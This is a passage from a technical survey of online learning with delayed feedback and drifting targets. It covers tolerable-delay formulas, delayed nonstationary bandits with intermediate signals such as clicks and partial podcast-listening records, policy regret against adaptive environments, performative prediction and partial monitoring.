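When the slopes are adversarial, the learner may get only one useful observation per delay. It needs about (GR/ε)² of them before the target has moved too far, so the limit on the delay scales with ε².

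### What a user has to measure

To apply the formulas, a user needs values for d, R, G and v. Errors in G matter most because an estimate that is ten times too high makes the calculated safe delay 100 times too short. The choice of units has no effect. For example, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit makes R and v 1.8 times larger and G 1.8 times smaller, so G²Rv stays the same.

The delay is the easiest to measure, although reports that are still missing complicate the average. Ryabchenko and colleagues prove that the delays over a game, counted from zero, have the same total as the backlogs, which are the numbers of reports missing before each decision. A user can therefore find the average delay by averaging the backlogs. If nine reports are missing on average, the average delay is nine rounds counted from zero, or ten in the convention where prompt feedback has d = 1.

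For a thermostat, R follows from the range of settings, but a model's parameters may have no natural range. In that case, the bound of Qiu and colleagues for unbounded sets uses the comparator's greatest distance from the starting point. Their learner can run without this distance, but a user needs it to choose a delay in advance. G is the steepest slope that any loss can have, so an estimate from past observations can be too low if steep losses are rare.

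The drift rate v is the hardest to determine, partly because it depends on the choice of comparator. *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) uses the term universal dynamic regret for regret against any comparator sequence. With this kind of regret, a user can choose a sequence that moves slowly but fits the losses less well. If the comparator has to be the best decision in every round, v may not be well defined. *Nonstationary Nonparametric Online Learning* (2019) points out that the path of the best decisions is unique only if the losses are strongly convex. If everyone in the office is comfortable anywhere between 20 and 22 degrees, every setting in that range is a best decision. Yang and colleagues take the longest path that the best decisions could trace, which here is 2 degrees per day, even though a constant setting of 21 would keep everyone comfortable.

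The measured drift also depends on how often the ideal is measured. If the ideal takes random daily steps of typically 0.1 degrees, its path length is about 0.08 degrees per day when measured daily, but about 0.008 degrees per day when measured every 100 days. For a random walk in continuous time, hourly measurements would give a path almost five times as long as daily ones, although the office would be no harder to heat. The calendar-time argument therefore depends on the comparator's path length staying the same when decisions become more frequent.

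Noise in estimates of the target can look like movement. Suppose a user estimates the ideal temperature every day with a random error of one degree. Even if the ideal never moves, successive estimates differ by about 1.1 degrees on average, more than 100 times the drift of 0.01 degrees in the earlier thermostat example. Comparing averages over blocks of 100 days reduces this false movement to about 0.001 degrees per day, but hides any real movement that reverses within a block.

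Awad and Sengar could set their delay-to-drift ratio on synthetic streams because they had created the drift themselves. They couldn't compute it for their six real datasets, whose drift was unknown, so they used delays of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of each stream's length.

According to *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024), many earlier methods either required knowing the drift in advance or needed several samples from each distribution to estimate it. Algorithms that adapt to unknown drift, such as Mild-OGD, have neither requirement and do about as well as the drift allows. But to tell beforehand whether that will be good enough, the user needs a limit on future drift, which they can't infer from past data without assuming the future will be similar.

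### Average error and the worst moment

The average regret can be within the tolerance even when the learner makes large errors for long periods. In the running example, suppose the game lasts 100 million rounds and the target jumps from one end of the range to the other 50 times. The path length is 100, so v is still one millionth. If reports are exact but arrive 100,000 rounds late, the learner is wrong by the full width of the range for 100,000 rounds after each jump and has no regret otherwise. Its regret is therefore 2 per round, the largest possible, for 5% of the game, and its average regret is 0.1, exactly what the formula allows.

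Bounds that hold over every interval, such as that of Jacobsen and colleagues, reduce the problem but give no useful guarantee over short periods. With a delay of 39 rounds and a fixed target, the main term of their bound falls to 0.1 per round only over intervals of about 15,600 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over 100 rounds, the main term and the term for older reports add up to about 2.6 per round, more than the largest possible regret. Some weakness of this kind is unavoidable because, if the target can jump without warning, no report about its new position arrives for d rounds, and no algorithm can guarantee a small error in that time.

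A guarantee for every moment therefore needs a limit on how far the target can move in each round, or at least within each delay. If v is a limit on movement per round and not an average, a learner with exact reports has a regret of at most Gdv in every round after the first reports arrive. *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Method for Non-Strongly Convex Time-Varying Optimization* (2026) similarly assumes that the losses change gradually, and bounds the excess loss in each round. Total regret in this setting still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which is a failure by the usual standard of regret theory, although the error in every round may be acceptably small.

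Noise also matters more at a single step than on average. *Stochastic Sequential Feedback Optimization for Wind Farm Control under Time-Varying Inflow* (2026) analyses both regret and the distance from the optimum at each step. Random errors in the gradients average out in the regret analysis, but they add a term proportional to the step size and the noise level to the single-step bound. This bound is on the expected distance, so the actual distance at a particular step can be larger.

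For drifting concepts, Hanneke and colleagues also bound the error in any chosen round with probability 1 − δ. If δ is 0.01, the bound may fail in 10,000 out of a million rounds on average, and the theorem doesn't rule out these failures occurring close together.

Finally, a bound on the error at a single moment may apply to a moment when the error is relatively low. *Distributed Asynchronous Discrete-Time Feedback Optimization* (2023) studies agents that compute, communicate and take measurements at different times while their objective changes at intervals. One of its theorems bounds the error at the agents' last step before each change, when they have had the most time to adjust to the current objective. This bound shrinks geometrically as the time between changes grows, but the error just after a change can be much larger.

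## Bandits with late outcomes, and early signals in their place

An online shop shows each visitor one of ten products and wants to learn which one leads to the most purchases. Its feedback is bandit feedback, since the shop learns nothing from a purchase about the products it didn't show. The feedback is also late, because many visitors take days or weeks to decide, and tastes may change in the meantime. Companies in this position often track clicks instead, which they see immediately. Whether that works depends on how stable the relation between clicks and purchases is.

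### Obsolete on arrival

Suppose the products' popularity changes abruptly every 1,000 visitors, and the shop finds out whether someone bought only 1,000 visitors later. By the time each result arrives, the popularity has already changed. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, point out that learning is then impossible. If the new popularity is unrelated to the old, regret grows in proportion to T however many results the shop collects.

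Their lower bound extends this argument to changes of any frequency. Divide the T rounds into M stretches of equal length. The average reward of each option stays fixed within a stretch and has no connection with its average in the next. To make the task easier, tell the learner when each stretch begins, so that it can discard its old observations and start again. It still faces two costs in every stretch. Finding the best of N options in T/M rounds costs at least about √(NT/M), as in any bandit problem with fixed rewards. And no result from the new stretch arrives in time for its first d decisions, so the learner has to guess and loses an amount proportional to d. Adding up the M stretches gives a regret of at least order

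√(NMT) + Md,

or T if that is smaller. With ten options and ten stretches in 10,000 rounds, the first term is 1,000. A delay of 100 rounds adds another 1,000, while a delay of 1,000 rounds, the length of a stretch, brings the total to its maximum.

If average rewards never change, delay adds to the regret a term that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, as *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) notes for stochastic losses. When rewards drift, every change adds that term again.

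The bound also limits the delay that a given tolerance allows. If changes come every L rounds, the average regret is at least of order √(N/L) + d/L, so it can stay below ε only if d is less than about

εL − √(NL).

For ten options, a tolerance of 0.1 and a change every 10,000 rounds, the longest tolerable delay is about 680 rounds, ignoring constants. If changes come every 1,000 rounds, finding the best option uses up the whole tolerance and leaves no room for delay.

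This condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. Vernade and colleagues expected existing change-detection algorithms to match the lower bound under delay, up to logarithmic factors. Three years later, Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues wrote in *Delayed Bandits* (2023) that no algorithm yet had a regret bound for switching rewards with delayed feedback.

### Prices and other continuous decisions

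When the learner sets a price or a temperature instead of choosing from a list, nearby decisions have similar losses, and the path length P can measure the target's movement. Wan and colleagues adapt Mild-OGD, their algorithm for delay and drift, to this kind of bandit problem. The new version, Mild-BGD, estimates slopes from randomly perturbed decisions, as the method of Flaxman and colleagues does. If the learner sets k quantities and the average delay is d̄, the expected dynamic regret is of order

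(√k T^(3/4) + √(d̄T)) × √(1 + P).

The target's movement multiplies both terms. As with a fixed target, delay therefore leaves the rate unchanged as long as d̄ is at most of order k√T.

The regret from delay and the regret from exploration add instead of multiplying, which isn't obvious because the slope estimates can be large. Each estimate is the observed loss times k/δ, where δ is the size of the perturbation. With one price and δ = 0.1, a loss of 1 produces an estimate of size 10, even if the true slope is never more than 1. Extending the proof for Mild-OGD directly would mean assuming that every missing report could cause an error that large, so the delay term would grow as δ shrank. Wan and colleagues instead split each estimate into its average, which is no larger than G, and random noise, and only the average enters the delay term. The noise has no preferred direction, so it adds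 the same amount to the bound whether the reports are late or prompt. The argument requires bounded losses that the adversary has chosen in advance.

If the target drifts at a constant rate v, this rate becomes useless in a long enough game. The perturbations shrink as T grows, the estimates become noisier, and the bound on average regret grows as T^(1/4). A learner that knows v can avoid this by choosing δ to suit the drift instead of the length of the game. With R, G and the largest loss all equal to 1, the theorem then gives an error floor of order

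√k v^(1/4) + √(d̄v).

For one price and a drift of one millionth per round, the first term is 0.03, and the second term is as large only when the delay reaches about 1,000 rounds. With full information, only the second term remains, so a bandit learner is less sensitive to moderate delays mainly because its error is already higher.

### Few reports instead of late ones

Feedback can also be prompt but scarce. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, mention users who tire of rating recommendations and experts whose judgments are expensive to collect for training AI models. In their setting, the learner may ask for a report in at most B of the T rounds, and average rewards change within a variation budget V. The best worst-case regret is of order

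T × (NV/B)^(1/3),

up to logarithmic factors. When B equals T, this is the cube-root rate of Besbes and colleagues.

The block argument behind that rate also explains the effect of B. In a block of m rounds, the learner has about mB/T reports, so it can't reliably detect a lead smaller than about √(NT/(mB)). A larger lead uses up more of V at each change, so the blocks have to be longer. With ten options, V = 1 and 10,000 rounds, a report every round gave ten blocks and a regret of order 1,000. With only 1,250 reports, there are five blocks of 2,000 rounds, each with 250 reports, a lead of 0.2 and a total regret of order 2,000. Removing seven eighths of the reports therefore only doubles the regret, whereas delaying all of them by the length of a block could make them worthless.

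Li and Li's algorithm, HyQue, does not need V as an input to allocate its budget. It runs copies of the bandit algorithm UCB1 on overlapping time scales. Each copy starts by collecting a batch of reports, then plays the options in the same proportions as in that batch without collecting more. HyQue restarts completely if new reports are inconsistent with old estimates, and it collects extra reports when its use of the budget falls behind schedule. It can fail to detect a change during the rounds without reports, and Li and Li count the resulting loss separately in their proof as "drift regret". The guarantee requires B to grow faster than T^(3/4) and V to lie between 1/N and √B/N.

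### Clicks before purchases

A shop can't always speed up its results, but it may see something useful sooner. In the model of Vernade and colleagues, the learner chooses an option and immediately observes one of S intermediate signals, such as a click. The reward, such as a purchase, arrives d rounds later. The model rests on two assumptions about the link between them:

- The chance of each signal may change over time, but the average reward after a given signal stays fixed.
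- Once the signal is known, the option has no further effect on the reward.

One example is a service that recommends books. The chance that a user downloads a book changes with the book's popularity. But a user who has downloaded a book is assumed to be as likely to read it this month as last month, whichever book it is.

An option's expected reward is then the sum, over all signals, of each signal's probability times the average reward that follows it. The simulations use three signals, with average rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. One option leads to them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so its expected reward is 0.64 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.70. Another has probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and an expected reward of 0.42. If the two options swap probabilities, the learner can detect the change from the signals almost at once. It doesn't have to wait for new rewards, because it already has the average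 reward for each signal.

### A short memory for signals and a long one for rewards

NSD-UCRL2, the algorithm of Vernade and colleagues, estimates the probability of each signal from only the last W rounds, since older rounds may be out of date. It estimates the average reward after each signal from every reward received so far.

1. For each option, it calculates how often each signal followed during the last W rounds, with a margin of error that is wider if it has rarely tried the option.
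2. For each signal, it averages all the rewards received so far and adds a margin of error.
3. For each option, it finds the most favourable signal probabilities within the margin, by shifting probability from the least valuable signals to the most valuable one.
4. It plays the option with the highest resulting value, observes the signal and later records the reward.

Suppose the estimated probabilities for an option are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the margin allows a shift of 0.1. Step 3 changes them to 0.2, 0.8 and 0, which raises the option's value from 0.42 to 0.48. An option the learner hasn't tried recently has a wide margin and therefore a high value, so the learner tries it again.

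After a change, the window contains outdated signals for up to W rounds, so M stretches cost at most about MW. At other times, a window of W rounds leaves an error of about √(NS/W) per round. The shortest sum of these costs comes from a window of about (T/M)^(2/3) (NS)^(1/3) rounds, and the regret is then of order

T^(2/3) (MNS)^(1/3) + √(ST) + Sd,

up to logarithmic factors. The delay appears only in the last term, which M doesn't multiply. It is the cost of finding out what the signals are worth, and the learner pays it once.

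Consider a million rounds with four options, three signals and a change every 10,000 rounds. If rewards also take 10,000 rounds to arrive, a learner that ignores the signals has regret at least proportional to T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound for NSD-UCRL2 is about 138,000, or 0.14 per round. With a delay of ten rounds, that bound is still 108,000, while the lower bound for methods that ignore signals is 21,000. On these rough figures, signals have a clear advantage only when the delay exceeds about 900 rounds, or 9% of the time between changes. Some of the gap at short delays may come from the algorithm or its analysis. Vernade and colleagues conjecture that the best possible rate is √(MNST) + d, which would be about 35,000 plus the delay, but they don't prove it. They also choose W using the number of changes, which a learner rarely knows.

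Their simulations have 8,000 rounds, four options and three signals. The options exchange signal probabilities after rounds 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000, which changes the best option each time. Delays are 100, 500 or 1,000 rounds, counted from zero, and the window is 800 rounds. Over 50 runs, NSD-UCRL2 and a Bayesian variant had lower average regret than UCB1 and a sliding-window version of UCB1, whose regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. When delays were long, the same was true even of a version of UCB1 that was given the exact time of each change. With a delay of 1,000 rounds, that version has no relevant results for half of each 2,000-round stretch. Choosing at random adds 0.265 to regret per round, so doing so for half the rounds adds about 1,060.

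Vernade and colleagues also tested what happens when the signals don't capture everything that affects the reward. In a fraction α of rounds, the signal was pure noise and the reward depended directly on the option. They first used the two options above, with fixed probabilities and no delay. The direct reward was 0.1 for the option that the signals favour and 0.9 for the other. At α = 0.1, the favoured option was still better, and NSD-UCRL2 did as well as UCB1. At α = 0.3, the other option was better, by 0.564 to 0.52. UCB1 found it, but NSD-UCRL2 failed because the more valuable signal still followed the worse option more often. NSD-UCRL2 cannot correct this error because it never compares the options' actual rewards.

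With changing probabilities and a delay of 500 rounds, NSD-UCRL2 still learned when α was small, and did much better than both versions of UCB1. At α = 0.5, none of the three solved the problem. An imperfect signal can therefore be better than a late outcome if it usually ranks the options correctly.

### When the link itself is adversarial

Vernade and colleagues let the probability of each signal change over time but keep the value of each signal fixed. Esposito and colleagues let the signal probabilities, the link from signal to loss, or both be adversarial. They compare the learner with the best single option in hindsight and find that the regret rate depends only on whether the link from signal to loss is adversarial.

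| Link from signal to loss | Best worst-case regret, up to logarithmic factors | N = 4, S = 3, d = 100, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic and fixed | √((N + min{S, d})T) | 265 |
| Adversarial | √((N + d)T) | 1,020 |

The adversarial rate is the same with signals as without them. To prove that signals can't improve it, Esposito and colleagues use two signals, one that always follows a particular option and one that follows every other option. The learner already knows which option it chose, so the signal adds no information. Only the losses are uncertain, and they arrive as late as before.

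When the link is fixed, the learner can replace a missing loss with an estimate. Esposito and colleagues' algorithm, MetaBIO, does this on top of any existing algorithm for delayed bandits. When a signal appears, MetaBIO counts the losses it has received after the same signal. If that count is at least the number of reports still missing, it immediately passes a slightly optimistic estimate of the average loss to the existing algorithm. Otherwise it waits for the real loss. With a fixed delay, the waiting adds up to at most about 2Sd² rounds in total, compared with dT without signals. In the example, that is 60,000 rounds instead of a million.

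Errors in the estimates add regret of order √(ST). If there are more signals than rounds of delay, it is better to ignore the signals. A second algorithm, MetaAdaBIO, therefore starts without using signals and switches to MetaBIO only when the accumulated delay exceeds about ST.

Esposito and colleagues ran five experiments of 10,000 rounds each, repeated 20 times. In the first, with four options, three signals and fixed delays of 50, 100 or 200 rounds, MetaBIO had much lower regret than the same underlying algorithm without signals. The second alternated between two sets of signal probabilities at increasingly long intervals. MetaBIO did better than UCB1 and NSD-UCRL2 in that experiment, although NSD-UCRL2 was designed for changing signals.

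The other experiments varied the number of signals. With eight options and a delay of 100, MetaBIO's advantage shrank as the number of signals rose from 4 to 12. With three signals and a delay of 20, MetaAdaBIO switched to using them and soon did about as well as MetaBIO. With 14 signals and a delay of only 4, MetaBIO did worse than the algorithm that ignored signals, and MetaAdaBIO correctly never switched to using them.

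### Predicting 60 days of listening

The theory so far treats a signal as a single event that provides all the information the learner gets before the outcome. Many real outcomes become clear gradually. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) studies podcast recommendations at Spotify, where the aim is to find shows that people keep listening to. The reward is the number of days on which a user listens to a show during the 60 days after discovering it. A new show therefore has no complete outcomes for two months, however many people try it, but each day reveals more of each user's outcome.

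The algorithm first uses data on older shows to estimate the average pattern of listening over 60 days, how much shows differ from one another, and how listening on one day predicts listening on later days. These estimates give it an initial probability distribution for listening to any new show. As partial records arrive, a Bayesian filter updates the distribution for all 60 days, so strong listening in the first week raises the forecast for the second month. To choose a recommendation, the algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which draws one random forecast for each show from its current distribution and picks the show with the highest draw. Shows with uncertain forecasts sometimes get high draws, so the algorithm keeps exploring them.

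The regret bound depends on how much partial records add to what complete records already reveal about a show's true average reward. Zhang and colleagues call this the Value of Progressive Feedback and measure it as mutual information. Under their Gaussian assumptions, if partial records halve the standard deviation of what remains unknown about a show, the main term of the bound on regret per user also halves. The learner has to wait the full 60 days if partial records reveal nothing, and does as well as with no delay if they reveal everything. The bound assumes the initial beliefs are correct.

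To test the method, the researchers estimated those beliefs from 200 shows that appeared between September and December 2021. They then simulated recommendations of 200 shows from January to March 2022, using real listening records. The algorithm did only slightly worse than one that received every 60-day outcome immediately. An algorithm that waited for complete outcomes performed poorly until day 60. A third used a quick proxy, whether the user returned on the day after discovering the show, but its regret kept growing because the proxy often favoured the wrong shows.

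The informative prior was essential. When the researchers replaced it with an uninformative one, the algorithm did no better than one that waited for complete outcomes. It still received the same early signals, but the new prior contained no information about what they implied for the following weeks.

Another simulation comes close to the case where every result is obsolete when it arrives. The catalogue always contained 60 shows, and each day a new show replaced the oldest, so a show left at about the time its first complete outcomes arrived. Over 340 days, waiting for complete outcomes was no better than using the next-day proxy, and the algorithm that used partial records had less than half the regret of either.

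Spotify then ran a two-month randomized test with hundreds of millions of users on a row of podcast suggestions on the app's home page. Both versions ranked shows by the chance that the user would try them, multiplied by the predicted number of listening days afterwards. The existing version predicted listening days from complete 60-day records and used a default value for new shows, while the new version also used partial records.

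| Change per recommendation seen | Recent shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| New listeners | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days | Over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | Over +50% | Over +10% |

Users in both groups saw almost the same number of recommendations, so the gains came from better choices of shows. Across all shows, the old version did better when measured only by new listeners. The test supports using partial records for prediction, but it didn't evaluate the full bandit algorithm, because neither version deliberately explored uncertain shows. Spotify later adopted the method for podcast recommendations in several parts of the app.

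### How fast the link may change

An early signal reduces the effective delay only if the learner can use it to predict the final outcome. NSD-UCRL2 and MetaBIO assume that the relation between signal and outcome is fixed. The Spotify method assumes that early listening predicts later listening for new shows much as it did for old ones, which held well enough between late 2021 and early 2022.

If the link between signals and rewards changes, the problem can become as hard as it is without signals. Suppose each option always leads to its own signal, and the average reward after each signal changes M times. The signals then add no information, so the lower bound of √(NMT) + Md applies again. The bound now depends on how often this link changes rather than how often tastes change.

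In the earlier example with three signals, a long memory can make this worse. Suppose the learner has played the better option for 2,000 rounds when the average reward after the first signal falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The option's expected reward falls from 0.70 to 0.30, so the other option, at 0.37, is now better. But a learner that averages all past rewards will switch only when its estimate for the first signal falls below 0.4, which, leaving aside margins of error, requires four new rewards for every old one. With a delay of 500 rounds, the learner needs about 8,500 rounds to switch. If it used only the last 500 rewards after that signal, it would need about 1,000 rounds, half of them waiting for the first new reward.

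A changing link between early signals and final outcomes doesn't always do harm. If the only signals are "click" and "no click", the product with the most clicks remains the best choice even if purchase rates change, as long as visitors who click buy more often than those who don't. This holds only if the product affects purchases through clicks alone. If one product attracts many curious visitors who never buy, the shop has to estimate a separate purchase rate for each product, which it can do only from late purchases. Even an accurate proxy may become misleading once a learner optimizes it, if the learner's choices damage something the proxy leaves out.

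When the link between an early signal and the final outcome drifts gradually, the error from delay is roughly how far the link moves before outcomes arrive. Suppose 10% of visitors who click go on to buy, and purchases take 30 days to confirm. If that share moves by 0.01 percentage points a day, the latest results are only 0.3 points out of date, even if the products' click rates change every hour. If it moves by 0.1 points a day, the results are 3 points out of date, nearly a third of the 10% rate.

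## Self-caused change, unseen losses and irreversible harm

The formulas for the longest tolerable delay assume that the learner's actions do not change the loss functions, that late feedback eventually reveals the losses, and that a mistake causes no further loss once the learner has corrected it. If any of these assumptions fails, shortening the delay may not help, and in some cases no delay is short enough.

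### Low regret while every option gets worse

Suppose a news site shows an honest or a misleading headline each day. If yesterday's headline was misleading, visitors distrust the site today, and the loss is 1 whichever headline it shows. Otherwise, the loss is 0.2 for an honest headline and 0 for a misleading one.

A site that always misleads loses nothing on the first day and 1 on every later day, or 9,999 over 10,000 days. Its static regret is zero, because an honest headline would also have lost 1 on each of those later days. Yet a site that is always honest loses only 2,000. Hedge would choose the misleading headline more and more often, because that headline does better than the honest one while visitors still trust the site and no worse once they don't.

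Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that static regret makes an impossible comparison here. The comparator plays one sequence of decisions while the environment reacts to another. They propose policy regret, which lets the environment react to the comparator too:

policy regret = (the learner's total loss) − min over y of (the total loss from playing y in every round).

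The misleading site's policy regret is 9,999 − 2,000 = 7,999. If past decisions don't affect losses, policy regret equals static regret.

No learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against an environment that can react to the whole past. With two options, every algorithm picks one of them in the first round with probability at least 1/2. An adversary who knows the algorithm can make all later losses 1 if the learner starts with that option, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is then at least about T/2, while always playing the other option loses nothing. Static regret is again zero, because both options have the same loss in every round.

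### Environments with a short memory

The result is better if each loss depends only on the current decision and the m decisions before it. For the news site, m is 1. Arora and colleagues show how to adapt any bandit algorithm to this case. The learner repeats each decision for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is greater than m, and gives the algorithm the average loss as a single observation. After the first m rounds of a batch, decisions from earlier batches no longer affect the loss, so the remaining rounds show the loss from using the same decision repeatedly. In batches of 47 days, the average daily loss is at least 0.98 for misleading headlines and at most 0.22 for honest ones.

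If the original algorithm has a regret bound of R(T), the new one satisfies

policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The first term is the usual regret over T/τ decisions, each counted τ times. The second covers the start of each batch, when the previous decision still affects the losses, and the third covers an unfinished batch at the end. For a standard bandit algorithm with two options, m = 1 and a million rounds, Arora and colleagues' formula gives a batch length of about 47 rounds and the bound is about 43,000, or 0.043 per round. The bound grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary regret. The same method works against a comparator that switches options a fixed number of times, and the bound then grows with roughly the cube root of that number.

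In their 2026 work on movement costs, Qiu and colleagues study continuous decisions and let the memory change from round to round. They compare the learner with a moving sequence of decisions and compute that sequence's losses from its own history, so their regret is a dynamic form of policy regret. If every loss depends on the previous b decisions, the main term of their bound is proportional to b. A delay of d multiplies the usual bound by √d, so a memory of b rounds raises the bound about as much as a delay of b² rounds. With R = G = 1, a drift of one millionth per round and a tolerance of 0.1, the rough limit on the delay was 10,000 rounds, and the corresponding limit on memory is 100 rounds.

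Long memory raises the regret bound less when only a few losses have it. If 1% of the losses depend on the previous 100 decisions and the rest only on the current one, the bound is about the same as for a constant memory of 10. However, the learner must know all the memory lengths in advance and see the whole loss function after each round.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains policy regret of order √T against an opponent who reacts to the learner's last m policies. The algorithm keeps each policy for an epoch and ends the epoch early if the data contradict the model behind it. Because policies change rarely, the opponent's memory adds only a term proportional to m log T. The result assumes that small changes in the learner's policy cause only small changes in the opponent's behaviour. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated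 Games* (2026) allows a stronger comparator, whose strategy can respond to the history of play and change over time. It still has to limit memory by requiring players to behave similarly after similar histories.

### Models that change their own data

When a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they predict. In their framework, each model produces its own distribution of data. A model is stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same model. It is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces.

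A stable model need not be optimal. In one of their examples, for some parameter values, the stable model gives an event a 75% chance and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model gives it an 83% chance, but it happens only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the outcome less uncertain, which reduces the squared error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

Perdomo and colleagues study repeated retraining, where each new model is the best one for the data that the last model produced. Let s be the sensitivity of the data, the most that their distribution can shift per unit of change in the model. Let β be the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data or the model, and let μ be the curvature of the loss. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

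q = sβ/μ < 1,

and each retraining multiplies the distance to that model by at most q.

For example, office staff might dress for the temperature they expect. Their ideal temperature is 22 degrees when the thermostat is at 22, and it moves by s degrees for each degree the setting moves. With losses of half the squared error, β and μ are both 1, so q equals s. If s is 0.5, retraining from 20 degrees gives 21, 21.5, 21.75 and so on towards 22. If s is 1.1, it gives 19.8, then 19.58, and eventually 15, the lowest setting allowed. Even then, the setting is never more than 0.7 degrees from the day's ideal, so someone watching the daily errors would have little warning that retraining is driving the temperature down.

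Retraining can also cycle. A forecast of congestion may keep drivers off a road, while a forecast of a clear road may attract them. In a simplified version by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever.

### Populations that respond gradually

People often take time to adjust to a new model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. If s limits the effect of each, retraining converges when

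s(1 + β/μ) < 1.

For the thermostat, the response builds up over time, so retraining now converges only if s is less than 0.5, instead of 1. If the setting rises permanently by one degree, the ideal rises by s on the first day but eventually by s/(1 − s), which reaches one degree when s is 0.5. If s is 0.6, the first day's response is small enough for retraining to converge, but the long-run response is 1.5 degrees, so retraining diverges.

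A delay in people's response to the model doesn't by itself make the condition for convergence stricter. Brown and colleagues consider several groups of equal size, where one reacts to the current model, another to the model from one round ago, and so on. Retraining still converges if q is less than 1, whether the learner retrains every round or waits until all the groups have caught up. In a simulation of credit scoring with three groups, retraining every round converged in fewer rounds, but waiting took fewer retrainings except when people responded very strongly to the model.

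The relative speeds of the learner and the population also affect what they converge to. Most work on people who adapt to a classifier assumes that the decision-maker acts first and people respond at once. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) shows that this order can reverse when the decision-maker updates faster than people adapt. If a bank revises its lending rule once a year and applicants adjust within weeks, the bank leads and has to anticipate their response. If it revises the rule every day and applicants take months to adjust, the applicants lead, because the bank is always responding to what they do.

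Zrnic and colleagues find that this reversal can benefit both sides, and that a decision-maker who can choose its update rate can bring about either order. The tolerable-delay formulas omit this effect. In them, faster correction only helps the learner follow the target more closely, but here it also changes how the target behaves.

Performative effects can also make the learner's data misleading. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study models that influence both the people in the data and the wider population, such as an app's existing and potential users. In the worst case, predictions come true for the people in the data but prove false for everyone else. They find a fundamental trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

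### Self-caused change with outside drift

In practice, data usually change for both reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models the data as a mixture in which a share α comes from an outside source that may drift, and the rest responds to the model. The outside share weakens the feedback, so q becomes (1 − α)sβ/μ. If half the data come from outside, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity.

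The stable model now moves over time. If q is less than 1, the total regret of retraining against the sequence of stable models is at most

G(e + P)/(1 − q),

where e is the initial distance from the stable model and P is the path length of the stable models. G now limits how much a model's loss can change when its effect on the data is included.

Lee and Zrnic assume prompt feedback, but their argument extends to late data. If each new model uses data that arrive with a delay of d, the stable model moves by dv in the meantime, and in a long game the average regret is at most Gdv/(1 − q). This stays within a tolerance of ε if

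d ≤ ε(1 − q)/(Gv).

That is the earlier limit for exact but late reports, multiplied by 1 − q. In the running example, feedback with q = 0.9 reduces the limit from 100,000 rounds to 10,000. If q is 1 or more, retraining may diverge even when data arrive promptly.

The drift rate v also depends on the feedback. Lee and Zrnic's bound on the movement of the stable model is 1/(1 − q) times what it would be without feedback. If outside forces alone would move the target by one millionth per round, feedback with q = 0.9 can raise v to ten times that, which lowers the limit on the delay to 1,000 rounds. Someone who measures only the outside drift could therefore overestimate the limit by a factor of 100. The calculation assumes that the learner sees the exact distribution of the data, so sampling noise would reduce the limit further.

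Lee and Zrnic ran simulations based on a credit-scoring dataset of 30,000 people, some of whom changed their features to get a better score. When the outside part of the data shifted at random each round, retraining had lower regret if that part faded quickly. When the outside part stayed fixed, retraining had lower regret if that part faded slowly, because it held the data steady.

Their guarantees against the best possible models are weaker. The learner has to try slightly different models to see how the population responds. If it can deploy two at once and the problem is convex, its regret is of order k(1 + P)√T for a model with k parameters. Without performative effects, the best bounds grow only with the square root of the path length P. If the target drifts at a constant rate, P grows in proportion to T, so the bound with performative effects grows faster than T and guarantees nothing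 in a long game.

### Stability without good outcomes

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the condition on q by letting the learner choose at random among all the models it has deployed. This mixture is stable, up to an error equal to the average static regret, for any learner whose static regret grows more slowly than T. The result needs no assumption about how people respond. It works because static regret bounds hold even when the losses react to the learner's decisions. A similar result holds when the data depend on the whole history of models.

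In the example where forecasts alternate between 0 and 1, if the learner retrains on all past data instead of only the latest, its forecasts are soon close to one half. The theorem also applies to gradient descent with delayed feedback. The average regret of gradient descent is then of order RG√(d/T), so a longer delay slows the approach to stability but doesn't prevent it.

However, Farina and Perdomo point out that a stable solution can be the worst one available. Always showing misleading headlines is stable because no other headline would do better with visitors who already distrust the site. Its loss, though, is almost five times that of always showing honest ones. Ordinary regret bounds rule out endless retraining cycles, at least for the mixture, but they can't show that the learner has reached a good outcome. A tolerance for average regret is useful here only if it refers to policy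 regret or loss under the optimal model.

### Feedback that never reveals the loss

All the bounds for late feedback assume that each report contains a loss or a slope. In partial monitoring, the learner instead receives after each decision a signal that may reveal little or nothing about the loss.

For example, a factory might buy T parts, one at a time, from either of two suppliers and never learn which parts fail. Supplier A's parts might always work and supplier B's always fail, or the reverse. The factory receives the same signals in both cases, so it makes the same choices. If each failure counts as a loss of 1, its regrets in the two cases add up to T, so its regret is at least T/2 in at least one of them. This is true even if every signal arrives immediately.

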